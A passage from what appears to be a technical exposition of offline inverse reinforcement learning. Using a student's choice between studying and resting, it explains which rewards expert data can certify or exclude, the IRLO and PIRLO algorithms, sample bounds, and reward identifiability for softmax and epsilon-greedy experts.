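The true reward is undecided. It rates resting above studying, so by the proposition no amount of expert data could certify it. The same is true of the reward of the student who is obsessed with $x$. Both students do something unpleasant for the sake of what comes later, and the learner can't confirm that they need to, because the data don't rule out that they could have rested and reached $x$ anyway.

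The reward of the student who dislikes resting is certified, but like the degenerate reward that Cao and colleagues describe, it only restates the behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues point out that giving 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to all others produces such a reward for any expert. Whatever the transition model, no policy can collect more than 0 in total and the expert collects exactly 0, so the sub-feasible set is never empty. They conclude that the restriction in Proposition 8.1 brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning.

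Some certified rewards do describe a student who wants to reach $x$. For example, if studying is worth 0, resting is worth −1, $x$ is worth 3 and every other state is worth 0, then studying is worth 3 in total and resting at most 2, so the reward is certified. But the data can't certify any reward that involves a sacrifice, where the student wants to reach $x$ and would rather be resting.

The data do exclude some rewards. The last student in the table gets 5 from resting, which exceeds the 2 that studying is worth in total, so this student would rest wherever resting led. If we keep the true rewards for studying and for the stage 2 states and vary only the reward for resting, anything up to −1 is certified, anything above −1 and up to 2 is undecided, and anything above 2 is excluded. But the data can only exclude combinations of rewards, so a reward of 5 for resting isn't ruled out in general.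 If $x$ were worth 10 instead of 3, studying would be worth 9 in total, and a reward of 5 for resting would be undecided.

I find the fifth student the most striking of the six. This student likes studying, dislikes resting and dreads $x$, which reverses every one of the true student's preferences. This student would also study if both actions led to $x$, because $x$ would then be unavoidable and studying would be more pleasant than resting. A learner who knew the environment could have excluded this reward, because if studying is strictly better than resting under one reward, it is strictly worse under the opposite reward. From the record alone, the learner can't tell the student's true preferences from their exact opposite.

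Lazzati and colleagues also tried the classification on real behaviour, using data from ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. Each trajectory had 400 stages, with three actions (turn left, turn right or continue), and they simplified the driving situation to 80 states. They took one driver at a time as the expert and used the trajectories of all ten drivers to estimate where actions lead, so they had more to go on than a single expert's record. They then tested three rewards with PIRLO, a cautious algorithm that allows for finite data:

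| Reward | Certified | Not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for whatever the driver does | 10 of 10 drivers | 10 of 10 |
| Penalties for an occupied right lane, a car in front and changing lane | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| The opposite of those penalties | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The data confirmed only the reward that copies the behaviour. A plausible account of what drivers care about was at best undecided, although the data did rule out its opposite, which they did not do in the student's case.

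I wouldn't put too much weight on this experiment. With only 80 states, the drivers no longer looked deterministic, and some samples contradicted the estimate of which states the expert reaches. Those samples were removed, and the paper reports that the behaviour-copying reward would otherwise have failed certification too. The plausible reward was also a hand-made approximation, so it may have failed for four drivers simply because it was a poor approximation for them.

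### Would a stricter definition help?

All of this uses the newer definition of the feasible set. Offline, a learner can infer less under the older definition, even though that definition requires optimality in every state.

The data don't determine where untried actions lead or what the expert would do in unvisited states. To be certain that a reward satisfies the older definition, the learner therefore has to check it against every transition model consistent with the data and every policy that agrees with the expert's on the support. The expert might take any action in an unvisited state, so every action there has to be optimal, wherever it leads.

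If every stage has at least one unvisited state, the certified rewards are "almost-constant" (Theorem B.2). At each stage $h$ after the first, the expert's action earns the same reward $k_h$ in every visited state, and every action earns $k_h$ in every unvisited state. Only an untried action in a visited state may earn less than $k_h$. The first stage is similar, except that the constant may differ between starting states.

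Most of the proof consists of comparing two actions in an unvisited state. Both have to be optimal in every consistent model:

- In a model where both actions lead to the same next state, they can only be equally good if their immediate rewards are equal.
- In a model where they lead to two different next states, and given that their immediate rewards are equal, those two states must have the same value.

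Since the two next states could be any pair, all states at the next stage must have the same value. The choice of action then doesn't affect future value, so the expert's action must maximize the immediate reward.

The student is never in $x$ or $y$ at stage 1, and never in $s_0$ or $y$ at stage 2, so the theorem applies. Among rewards that depend only on the state at stage 2, the certified ones describe students who are indifferent between $x$, $y$ and $s_0$ and who find studying at least as pleasant as resting. This excludes the student who wants $x$ and dislikes resting, whom the newer definition certifies. The learner saw in every trajectory that studying leads to $x$, but this no longer helps, because the certified rewards depend only on which states appear in the data and what the expert does there. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that this set is not an interesting target for learning.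 I think this is also the best argument for their newer definition, which doesn't describe the expert in states it never enters but can certify some rewards in which the future matters.

### What the proposition does not claim

Proposition 8.1 is about which rewards are certain to be compatible with the expert's behaviour, not which rewards are likely or which one the expert has. It does not imply that the data are evidence against the true reward. The true reward is always in the super-feasible set, because the true environment is one of the models consistent with the data, and the expert is optimal in that environment under the true reward.

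Certification is also not evidence that a reward is the right one. Someone who goes to the dentist twice a year surely finds the visit less pleasant than staying at home and goes for the sake of their teeth. We can't certify that explanation from a record of their visits, but we can certify one in which they enjoy the dentist's chair and don't care about their teeth. The certificate only means that a person with those tastes would also go to the dentist, no matter what staying at home would lead to. It doesn't show that this person, or experts in general, enjoy what they do.

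In *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli call the members of the feasible set equally plausible candidates for the expert's reward. That seems right if the demonstrations are the only evidence. Most of us would still favor the ordinary explanation of the dentist visits, but we would be relying on knowledge of people and teeth that the demonstrations don't contain.

One could make this reliance explicit by assigning prior probabilities to rewards and transition models. If the prior made every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the true reward would have a one in three chance of making studying optimal. Observing the student would shift the probabilities somewhat by eliminating combinations such as the true reward with a $u$ of 0.9. But the entire shift comes from the first trajectory, and it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the combinations under which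 studying is strictly best.

Another objection is that certification is all or nothing, so a reward that fails narrowly in one unusual environment counts the same as one that fails badly. Lazzati and colleagues address this by measuring how compatible a reward is, based on how far the expert's total reward falls short of the best possible total. Under the true reward, the student's shortfall is 0 if resting leads to $y$ and 2 if it leads to $x$. This measure is more informative than a yes or no, but it still depends on where resting leads, and in the offline setting Lazzati and colleagues again needed "robust" versions that allow for every consistent model.

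Picking an undecided reward and using it is also consistent with the proposition. Lazzati and Metelli do something similar when they average over a bounded part of the feasible set. They present the average as a way to make a decision without further information, and don't claim to have recovered the expert's reward.

Finally, the result depends on the learner not knowing where the untried actions lead. If it knows where one of them leads, and that differs from where the expert's action leads, then by Proposition 8.2 some certified reward gives the untried action a higher immediate reward than the expert's.

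## How much does knowledge of the untried actions help?

Suppose the learner finds out that resting leads to $y$. It might have a second dataset, from a behavioural policy that sometimes rests, or someone might have given it a complete model of the environment. The learner can then use the inequality for the feasible set directly. For the student it reads

$$r_1(s_0,\text{rest}) - r_1(s_0,\text{study}) \;\leq\; V_2(x) - V_2(y).$$

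Under the true reward, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3, so the learner can now certify the true reward from the data. It can confirm that the student gives up something pleasant for $x$, which it could not do from the student's own trajectories alone, however many it had.

The learner now knows every transition that could occur in this small problem, so no reward stays undecided. Of the three undecided rewards in the earlier table, the learner can certify the true one and the obsessed student's, and exclude the opposite of the true reward.

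However, the obsessed student's reward also passes the test. If the student gives up 2 by studying, then $x$ must be worth at least 2 more than $y$, but the difference could be 2.1 or 300. If studying led to $x$ only some of the time, a student with a difference of 2.1 would stop studying once the probability fell below about 95%, whereas the obsessed student would keep studying at almost any probability. So knowing where resting leads removes the uncertainty that offline data add, but not the ambiguity that remains even when the environment is fully known.

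### Which sacrifices can the data certify?

Proposition 8.2 of Lazzati and colleagues generalises the example. Suppose the expert reaches state $s$ at stage $h$ and takes action $a^E$ there, and the learner knows the next-state probabilities of some other action $a$. If these differ from those of $a^E$, then some certified reward has $r_h(s,a) > r_h(s,a^E)$. If the learner doesn't know them, no certified reward satisfies this inequality, by Proposition 8.1.

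The published proof starts from the inequality behind Proposition 8.1, substitutes the known probabilities into both sums, and uses a reward that makes the expert's sum larger. The proof also requires that the expert stay optimal no matter where the remaining untried actions lead, which an explicit construction shows.

Let $G$ be the set of next states that $a^E$ makes more likely than $a$ does, and let $d$ be the difference between the two actions' probabilities of landing in $G$. Since the two distributions differ, $d > 0$. Now define a reward as follows:

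- At stage $h+1$, every action earns 1 in the states of $G$ and 0 in all other states.
- In $s$ at stage $h$, the action $a$ earns $d$ and the expert's action earns 0.
- Every other alternative to the expert's action, in any state the expert reaches at stage $h$ or earlier, earns −1.
- Everything else earns 0.

All rewards after stage $h+1$ are zero, so in every consistent model a state at stage $h+1$ has value 1 if it is in $G$ and 0 otherwise. Compared with the expert's action, taking $a$ in $s$ gives $d$ more immediate reward and $d$ less expected value at the next stage, so the two actions are equally good. By backward induction, every state up to stage $h+1$ has a value between 0 and 1, so an alternative with a penalty of 1 can never gain more than 1 in later value. The expert is therefore optimal in every consistent model, even though the reward for $a$ is $d$ higher than the reward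 for $a^E$.

The construction needs a stage after $h$. At the last stage it makes no difference where an action leads, so a certified reward can never favour an alternative there, however much the learner knows. (The proposition as published doesn't mention this exception.)

The two actions must also have different consequences. If the learner found out that resting leads to $x$ just as studying does, every certified reward would still make studying at least as pleasant as resting. This would be correct, because a student who preferred resting would rest if both actions led to $x$.

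The difference between the actions' consequences limits the size of the sacrifice. If studying leads to $x$ 51% of the time and resting 50% of the time, then giving up 2 to study makes sense only if $x$ is worth at least 200 more than $y$. When an action changes the odds only slightly, every certified explanation of a sacrifice involves very high stakes.

### Three kinds of coverage

Proposition 8.2 promises only that some certified reward involves a sacrifice. Whether the data certify the true reward depends on what else they cover.

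Suppose the course has a third stage, an exam, and being in $x$ earns the reward of 3 only at the exam. Studying leads to $x$, where the student stays until then. In the second dataset, students who rest go to $y$ and then idle until the exam, so the learner knows exactly where resting leads. But nobody in the data has tried cramming in $y$, so for all the learner knows, cramming leads to $x$ and carries no penalty. Resting could then be worth $1 + 3 = 4$, against 2 for studying, which leaves the true reward undecided again.

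So it matters which parts of the environment the data cover:

- Coverage of the expert's states, with the expert's own actions there, reveals the expert's policy and what follows from it. The restriction in Proposition 8.1 applies in full.
- Coverage of the alternative actions in those states reveals their immediate consequences. This is enough to certify some rewards that involve a sacrifice, and in a two-stage problem it is enough to find the feasible set.
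- Coverage of everything that any policy could reach from the start makes the sub-feasible, feasible and super-feasible sets equal. The learner then knows all the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, but still not which one the expert has.

We can often certify a particular reward without complete coverage. For example, if cramming were so unpleasant that nobody would do it even to reach $x$, we wouldn't need to know where it leads.

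A known model of the environment gives the learner complete coverage, and the learner may well have one for a board game or a simulated robot. In other cases the model is an assumption. A learner who wrongly believes that resting leads to $y$ will certify the true reward in an environment where that reward doesn't explain the behaviour.

A second dataset has a similar weakness, because it must come from an environment with the same transition model. Suppose the students who rest already know the material and pass the exam anyway. Unless the state includes what each student knows, we will infer from their data that resting leads to $x$, which may be false for the student we are trying to understand.

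### IRLO and PIRLO

Lazzati and colleagues turn these ideas into two algorithms, which take the expert's dataset, the behavioural dataset and a candidate reward, and classify the reward. They assume that in the expert's states the behavioural policy sometimes takes the expert's action, mainly because this simplifies the analysis. The simpler algorithm, IRLO, works like this:

1. List every state that appears in the expert's dataset at each stage, and read off the action the expert took there.
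2. List every combination of state, action and stage in the behavioural dataset, and estimate its transition probabilities from how often each next state followed.
3. Starting from the last stage, compute an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every action. For a combination in the data, both use the estimated probabilities. For a combination that never occurs, they assume the best and the worst next state respectively.
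4. Certify the reward if, in every state on the expert's list, the expert's action is worth at least as much as the optimistic value of each alternative. Exclude it if some alternative beats the expert's action even on its pessimistic value.

The computation is cheap, with a running time proportional to $HS^2A$.

IRLO's weakness is that it treats its estimates as exact. After seeing a single student rest and end up in $y$, it estimates that resting always leads to $y$ and certifies the true reward. If resting led to $x$ half the time, resting would be worth 2.5 under that reward and studying only 2, so the certificate would be wrong, and IRLO would issue it with probability one half.

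PIRLO guards against this by putting a margin of error around each estimated distribution, which shrinks as observations accumulate. To certify a reward, it compares the expert's lowest plausible value with each alternative's highest. To exclude a reward, it compares the expert's highest plausible value with an alternative's lowest. The two sides of a comparison may use different transition models, although a real environment has only one. This makes PIRLO more cautious than necessary, but an exact test would require solving a kind of optimisation problem that is hard in general.

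In return, PIRLO has a property called inclusion monotonicity. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every reward it certifies is in the feasible set and every reward it excludes is outside it, however little data PIRLO has. An algorithm that never certified or excluded any reward would also have this property. But PIRLO also guarantees that, as the data grow, the set of rewards it certifies approaches the true sub-feasible set and the set it does not exclude approaches the true super-feasible set.

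We can use the published margin to calculate the number of observations of resting that PIRLO needs for the student. The table assumes that all these observations end in $y$, that the behavioural data cover both actions at both stages, and that $\delta$ is 5%.

| Value of $x$ in the candidate reward | Value of studying | Observations of resting needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 299 | 5 |
| 3 (the true reward) | 2 | about 50 |
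| 2.1 | 1.1 | about 3,400 |

A test of the true reward alone would need only eight observations. PIRLO needs more because its guarantee covers all rewards at once and its margin is loose when all the observations agree.

The order of the rows matters more than the exact numbers. The most exaggerated reward is certified first because it leaves the most room for error about where resting leads. So when a small dataset certifies one reward and leaves another undecided, that is no evidence that the first is closer to the truth.

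### What the sample bounds mean

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of behavioural trajectories that IRLO needs is at most

$$\frac{H^3 Z \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S_{\max}\right) + \frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_{\min}}}.$$

Here $Z$ is the number of combinations of state, action and stage that the behavioural policy can reach, $S_{\max}$ is the largest number of states it can reach at any one stage, and $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely reachable combination. The first term is the amount of data needed to estimate the transition probabilities accurately, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies it by four. The second is the amount needed to observe every reachable combination at least once, and is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\rho_{\min}$ when $\rho_{\min}$ is small.

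PIRLO's bound has an additional term,

$$\frac{H^6 \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\rho^E_{\min}\,\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + S_{\max}\right),$$

where $\rho^E_{\min}$ is the probability with which the behavioural policy visits the least likely of the expert's own combinations. This is the price of inclusion monotonicity. Doubling the horizon multiplies the term by 64, and a behavioural policy that rarely does what the expert does makes it larger still. Lazzati and colleagues did not prove matching lower bounds, so a better algorithm or a better analysis may bring the price down.

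The accuracy $\epsilon$ measures how far the estimated sets are from the true sub- and super-feasible sets, counting errors less where the behavioural policy rarely goes. It doesn't measure the distance from the expert's reward. With expert data alone, the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the learner needs fewer trajectories. This is because the target is easier, as the sub-feasible set then contains only rewards that satisfy Proposition 8.1.

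A learner also needs less data if it treats combinations as untried when the behavioural policy visits them with less than some chosen probability. The certified set then loses some true statements, but the remaining certificates are still valid.

### The highway data again

In the highway experiment, even a second dataset of other drivers' trajectories was not enough for PIRLO to certify the more plausible explanation of the driving, which it left undecided at best. It certified only the reward for copying the expert's behaviour, and certifying that reward requires no knowledge of the untried actions.

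The size of the problem may be part of the reason. The original data described each situation with 25 continuous features of the car and the surrounding traffic, which Lazzati and colleagues reduced to five discrete ones: whether the left, the right and the road ahead were free, whether the car was changing lane, and which of five speeds it was travelling at. PIRLO as published keeps separate counts for every stage, so 80 states, 3 actions and 400 stages give 96,000 combinations, of which a single trajectory visits only 400. Assuming that traffic behaves the same way at every stage would make much better use of the data.

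The researchers removed samples as contradictory when the pooled data showed the expert's action leading to a state missing from that expert's own record. The simplified states made such cases more common. So the undecided results could reflect missing alternatives, too few observations or a poor description of the road, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Coverage measured against one policy

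*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) takes a different approach to the same offline problem, and its result looks much more favourable. The goal is to estimate the reward mapping, the formula from the discussion of potential shaping that turns a choice of values $V$ and gaps $G$ into a feasible reward. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism, estimates the transition probabilities, puts them into the formula, and subtracts a penalty that is larger for actions with fewer observations.

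It guarantees that, for any state and action, the estimated reward is never higher than the correct one for the same $V$ and $G$. It also guarantees that the values under the two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average along the path of a chosen evaluation policy. If that policy is nearly optimal, an agent trained on the estimated reward in the same environment will do nearly as well as possible under the correct one.

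How much data is needed depends on concentrability, which compares how often the evaluation policy and the behavioural policy visit each state-action pair. Suppose the evaluation policy rests half the time and the behavioural policy rests one time in twenty. The ratio for resting is then 10, and if the behavioural policy never rests, the ratio is infinite. The usual coefficient is the largest ratio, while Zhao and colleagues need only a bound $C^\star$ on an average of the ratios. They prove that about $H^4 S^2 C^\star/\epsilon^2$ trajectories are enough, and that in the worst case any algorithm needs at least about $H^2 S C^\star \min(S,A)/\epsilon^2$.

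If the data consist only of the expert's trajectories and the expert is also the evaluation policy, $C^\star$ is 1, the smallest value the lower bound covers. This is consistent with the negative result because the comparison of values follows only the expert's path and never involves an untried action.

The other half of the guarantee, that the estimate must not be too high, limits the rewards of those actions. The true student's reward comes from the values 2 for $s_0$, 3 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, with a gap of 1. In an environment where resting led to $x$, the same numbers would give resting a reward of $2 - 3 - 1 = -2$. Expert data can't distinguish the two environments, so the estimate must not be too high in either. The algorithm therefore has to give resting a reward of at most −2, although its true reward is 1, while studying gets about −1. (Their paper limits the size of rewards, so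 strictly one should divide all these numbers by three.) The same calculation works for any untried action, so with expert data alone, the estimated rewards of untried actions also satisfy the condition in Proposition 8.1.

An agent trained on this reward will study, as it should. But it will keep studying under the rule that lets everybody reach $x$, when the true student would rest. Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for transfer, assuming the new environment is similar enough to the old one. If the behavioural policy rests often enough, the penalty shrinks and the estimate for resting approaches the correct 1. Even then, the data don't determine $V$ and $G$, so someone has to choose them.

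Lazzati and colleagues object that this target requires the expert to be optimal in every state, which offline data can establish only if they cover the whole space. With partial coverage, the method produces rewards that make the expert only approximately optimal, and only if the behavioural policy is close enough to the expert's. Yet the reward that merely copies the behaviour makes the expert exactly optimal regardless of what the data cover. The objection is sound if the aim is to identify the rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour. It matters less if the aim is to train an agent in the same environment, which is what the guarantee of Zhao and colleagues is designed for.

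Concentrability comes from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include the rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that covering a single optimal policy is necessary and sufficient in that setting. If the concentrability coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee improvement over the policy that collected the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from data, because it depends on the unknown optimal policy.

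In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert's data show an optimal policy, so the learner can estimate how well the data cover it. But covering the optimal policy is no longer enough, because the expert's reasons for choosing it depend on what the alternatives would have earned.

### Larger problems and less skilled demonstrators

Later work extends these results in several directions without removing the need for coverage. In their 2025 paper on reward compatibility, Lazzati and colleagues present an offline algorithm called CATY-OFF-IRL, which estimates the expert's shortfall in the best and the worst consistent environment. For the true student, the worst-case shortfall drops from 2 to 0 once the learner knows that resting leads to $y$. The number of trajectories needed to estimate the transition model grows at most in proportion to

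$$\frac{H^4 \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{\epsilon^2 d_{\min}}\left(S + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $d_{\min}$ reflects how well the dataset covers the environment. The same rate holds for experts who aren't quite optimal.

These results apply to problems small enough to list every state. For larger problems, Lazzati and colleagues have an online algorithm that describes states by features, but no offline counterpart, because their definition of coverage doesn't extend to that setting. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a theorem from ordinary offline reinforcement learning that gives some reason for caution. Even when the data cover all $d$ features well, the learner can still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $H$ is the number of stages. With 10 features and 20 stages, that is about 95 trillion. Theorists therefore often make the much stronger assumption that the data cover every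 state-action pair that some policy can reach.

The behavioural policy can provide information about the reward as well as the environment if the learner knows roughly how good the policy is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who share a reward and a fixed transition model, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the optimum. With rewards scaled to add up to 1, the paper proves that adding a demonstrator strictly shrinks the set of possible rewards if its limit is below $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the number of state-action pairs already in the data and $\alpha$ is the share of its time the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. For example, if the data cover ten pairs and the new demonstrator spends a fifth of its time elsewhere, a limit below 0.02 is enough.

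In the student's case, suppose a second student with the same reward always rests, and we know that this loses at most 1.5. Studying is then better than resting by at most 1.5, so if resting is 2 more pleasant than studying, $x$ can be worth at most 3.5 more than $y$. This rules out the difference of 300. Watching the second student rest would not rule it out by itself, so someone also has to supply the limit of 1.5 on the loss.

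## Which kinds of randomness in the expert's choices carry information?

Now suppose we have no limit on anyone's losses, but a single student sometimes studies and sometimes rests. The record then shows where resting leads, so the restriction in Proposition 8.1 no longer applies. It may also show how much better studying is than resting, but only if the student rests less often when the loss from resting is larger.

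An expert's random choices can show where an action leads without revealing anything about the reward. A student who tosses a coin every morning and rests on heads shows the learner where resting leads. But this student would rest half the time whether $x$ was worth 3 or 300, so how often the student rests carries no information about the reward.

### Two models of a softmax expert

A softmax expert's frequencies do depend on the values of the actions. With temperature $\lambda$, the probability of each action is

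$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_h(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q_h(s,b)/\lambda\big)}.$$

For the true student, studying is worth 2 and resting is worth 1. At a temperature of 1, the student therefore studies with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 73.1\%$, which was rounded to 73% earlier.

Kang derives this formula in two ways. The first gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a q_a \log q_a$, which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. At a temperature of 1, a student who studies with probability $q$ collects

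$$2q + (1-q) - q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$$

on average. The derivative is $1 - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is zero when $q/(1-q) = e$, and that gives 73.1% again. The same calculation with more actions gives the general formula. Since the agent also looks forward to later bonuses, the value of a state becomes $V_h(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp(Q_h(s,a)/\lambda)$, which is slightly more than the value of its best action. (If $x$ and $y$ offer equally many actions at stage 2, the later bonus is the same in both, and studying is still better than resting by exactly 1.)

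The second derivation comes from the random-utility model in economics. Here the student always takes the best action, but which action is best changes from day to day. Each action's value gets a random shock, such as a headache or fine weather, which the student knows about and the observer doesn't. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a shock below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. The student studies when studying has the higher total, and the probability of that is

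$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(z-2)}\exp\big(-e^{-(z-2)}\big)\,\exp\big(-e^{-(z-1)}\big)\,dz = e^2\int_0^\infty \exp\big(-u(e^2+e)\big)\,du = \frac{e^2}{e^2+e}.$$

The last factor in the first integral is the probability that resting's total is below $z$, and the factors before it are the density of studying's total at $z$. Substituting $u = e^{-z}$ gives the second integral, which again equals 73.1%.

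Kang proves that if the entropy bonus has weight 1 and the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, any given reward leads to the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories in both models. No one could therefore tell from an offline record whether a student likes variety or has tastes that fluctuate.

The shape of the shocks' distribution matters. If the shocks were normal with the same variance, studying 73.1% of the time would mean that studying is better by about 1.12, instead of 1 under the Gumbel model. The two models differ more for rare actions. For an action that the expert takes once in a million times, the Gumbel model implies a disadvantage of 13.8 and the normal model one of 8.6. The learner has to assume one of the models, and with only two actions it can't tell from the record which is right.

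### From log-odds to the reward

Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda\big(\log \pi_h(a \mid s) - \log \pi_h(b \mid s)\big) = Q_h(s,a) - Q_h(s,b).$$

Econometricians call this the Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Hotz and Miller. For the student, $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$, so the learner finds that studying is better than resting by 1. If the student were deterministic, the learner could infer only that studying was at least as good as resting.

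One more step leads to the reward. The formula for the value of a state implies that $Q_h(s,a) = V_h(s) + \lambda \log \pi_h(a \mid s)$. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') + \lambda \log \pi_h(a \mid s).$$

This is the earlier formula for feasible rewards with $-\lambda \log \pi_h(a \mid s)$ in place of the gap $G_h(s,a)$. The softmax expert's action frequencies determine the gap, so it is no longer free.

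The values $V$ are still free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of $V$ there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has $V$ as its value function. With a finite horizon, one can check this by working backwards. At the last stage, $Q_H = V_H + \lambda \log \pi_H$, so the value of a state is $V_H + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)$. The probabilities add up to 1, so this is just $V_H$, and the same step works at every earlier stage. (Their own proof is for a process that runs forever, where there is no last stage to start from, and it relies on discounting.)

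Two rewards that lead to the same softmax policy can therefore differ only in $V$, that is, by potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar proved this in 2002 for the economists' model, and Cao and colleagues did so for the version with an entropy bonus. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward is 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 free, one for each state. A deterministic expert in the same problem provides only 20 bits.

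The theorem assumes that the learner knows both the policy and the transition model. With enough demonstrations from a softmax expert, the learner can estimate both, because the expert takes every action with positive probability. Cao and colleagues also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which ensures that every state and action recurs. With a finite horizon, the demonstrations eventually cover every state and action that any policy could reach from the start, so the learner needs no second dataset.

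A deterministic record left the true reward and its exact opposite both undecided. At a temperature of 1, a student with the opposite reward would study only 26.9% of the time, so a few dozen observations would usually be enough to tell the two apart. (The student who loves resting would study only 4.7% of the time.)

The remaining ambiguity still matters. Suppose a second student gets −1 from studying, −2 from resting, and 3 in both $x$ and $y$. Studying is worth 2 and resting is worth 1, so this student also studies 73.1% of the time. In a new environment where resting led to $x$, resting would be worth 4 to the true student, who would study only 11.9% of the time. The second student would still study 73.1% of the time. No amount of data from the old environment would reveal that the two students have opposite preferences in the new one.

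Recovering a single reward requires choosing $V$, which is easy to do without noticing. Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives $r = \lambda \log \pi$, which only restates the behaviour. Studying then earns −0.31, resting earns −1.31, and $x$ and $y$ are equally good. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods implicitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, which amounts to assuming that $V$ is constant. Choosing $V$ on better grounds requires evidence from other environments or assumptions from outside the data.

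### Random actions without magnitudes

An epsilon-greedy expert picks an action uniformly at random with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the best action. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.2$, it takes the better action 90% of the time.

| Type of expert | True student studies | Student obsessed with $x$ studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 100% | 100% |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 90% | 90% |
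| Softmax, temperature 1 | 73.1% | practically 100% |

The epsilon-greedy student rests often enough for the learner to find out where resting leads, but how often it rests depends only on $\epsilon$, not on how much worse resting is than the best action. Rolland and colleagues point out that such a policy reveals which action has the highest expected value but nothing about its advantage over the others. The learner therefore knows all the inequalities that the reward must satisfy but no magnitudes, just as it would with a deterministic expert and a complete second dataset.

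A learner that mistook this student for a softmax expert with a temperature of 1 would conclude that studying is better by $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$. It would get the same answer for the true student, for whom the difference is 1, and for the obsessed student, for whom it is 298.

Even an expert that prefers to vary its actions may not reveal enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) compares two experts who choose between an action with reward 0 and an action with reward 2. The first gets an entropy bonus and takes the better action 88% of the time, from which the learner can recover the difference of 2. The second instead gets a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared action probabilities. This also favours mixing, but too weakly to outweigh the difference in reward, so the expert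 always takes the better action. It would behave the same way if the worse action had any reward below 0, so the learner cannot recover the difference.

The second expert takes both actions only when their rewards differ by less than 1. If the difference were 0.5, this expert would take the better action 75% of the time, and the learner could work out the difference exactly. Above 1, the expert always takes the better action, so the learner can infer only that the difference is at least 1. An expert with an entropy bonus never gives up an action completely, however large the difference in reward, because the marginal benefit of raising an action's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

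The example also contradicts a claim by Rolland and colleagues that their identification results hold for any strongly convex, differentiable substitute for entropy. The squared penalty is such a substitute, but the results also require the expert to give every action a positive probability.

Outside constraints can distort the frequencies too. In another example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the entropy-seeking expert would take the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule limits it to 75%. A learner who doesn't know about the rule calculates a difference of $\log 3 = 1.1$ instead of the true difference of 2. A learner who knows the rule still can't recover the exact difference, because every difference of at least 1.1 would lead to the same behaviour.

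### Nearly deterministic experts

The identification theorem holds at every positive temperature. But at a temperature of 0.1, the odds of resting are $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, and at 0.05 they are about 1 in 485 million. A student with such a low temperature is effectively deterministic, even though unlimited data would identify the reward up to shaping.

With $N$ trajectories and a probability $q$ of studying, the standard error of the estimated difference in value is approximately $\lambda/\sqrt{Nq(1-q)}$ when $N$ is large. The table gives the number of trajectories needed to estimate the true difference of 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, assuming the learner knows the temperature.

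| Temperature | How often the student rests | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | about 154,000 |
| 1 | 26.9% | about 2,000 |
| 0.4 | 7.6% | about 900 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 | about 85,000 |

(The last figure is rough, since 85,000 trajectories would contain only about four rests.) A very high temperature is almost as uninformative as a very low one, because the student then chooses nearly at random and the value of studying hardly affects how often he studies. The most informative student makes occasional mistakes, and makes the ones that lose more reward less often.

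If the student never rests in 1,000 trajectories, the learner can still conclude that the chance of resting is probably below 0.3%. At a temperature of 0.1, this means that studying is better by at least 0.58. That is more than a deterministic student would reveal, but it is still only a lower bound on the difference.

All these calculations assume that the learner knows the temperature. Multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same positive number leaves the softmax policy unchanged, so the learner can infer rewards from behaviour only in units of the temperature. At a temperature of 298, even the student obsessed with $x$ would study 73.1% of the time. A learner that doesn't know the temperature can identify the reward only up to shaping and positive rescaling.

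For one person with a constant temperature, this is again only a harmless choice of units, but it is a bigger problem if the temperature varies. Suppose a student studies 73% of the time on weekdays and 95% of the time on Sundays. Studying may be about three times as advantageous on Sundays, or the student may just be paying more attention then, and the frequencies fit both explanations.

### How fast do the estimates improve?

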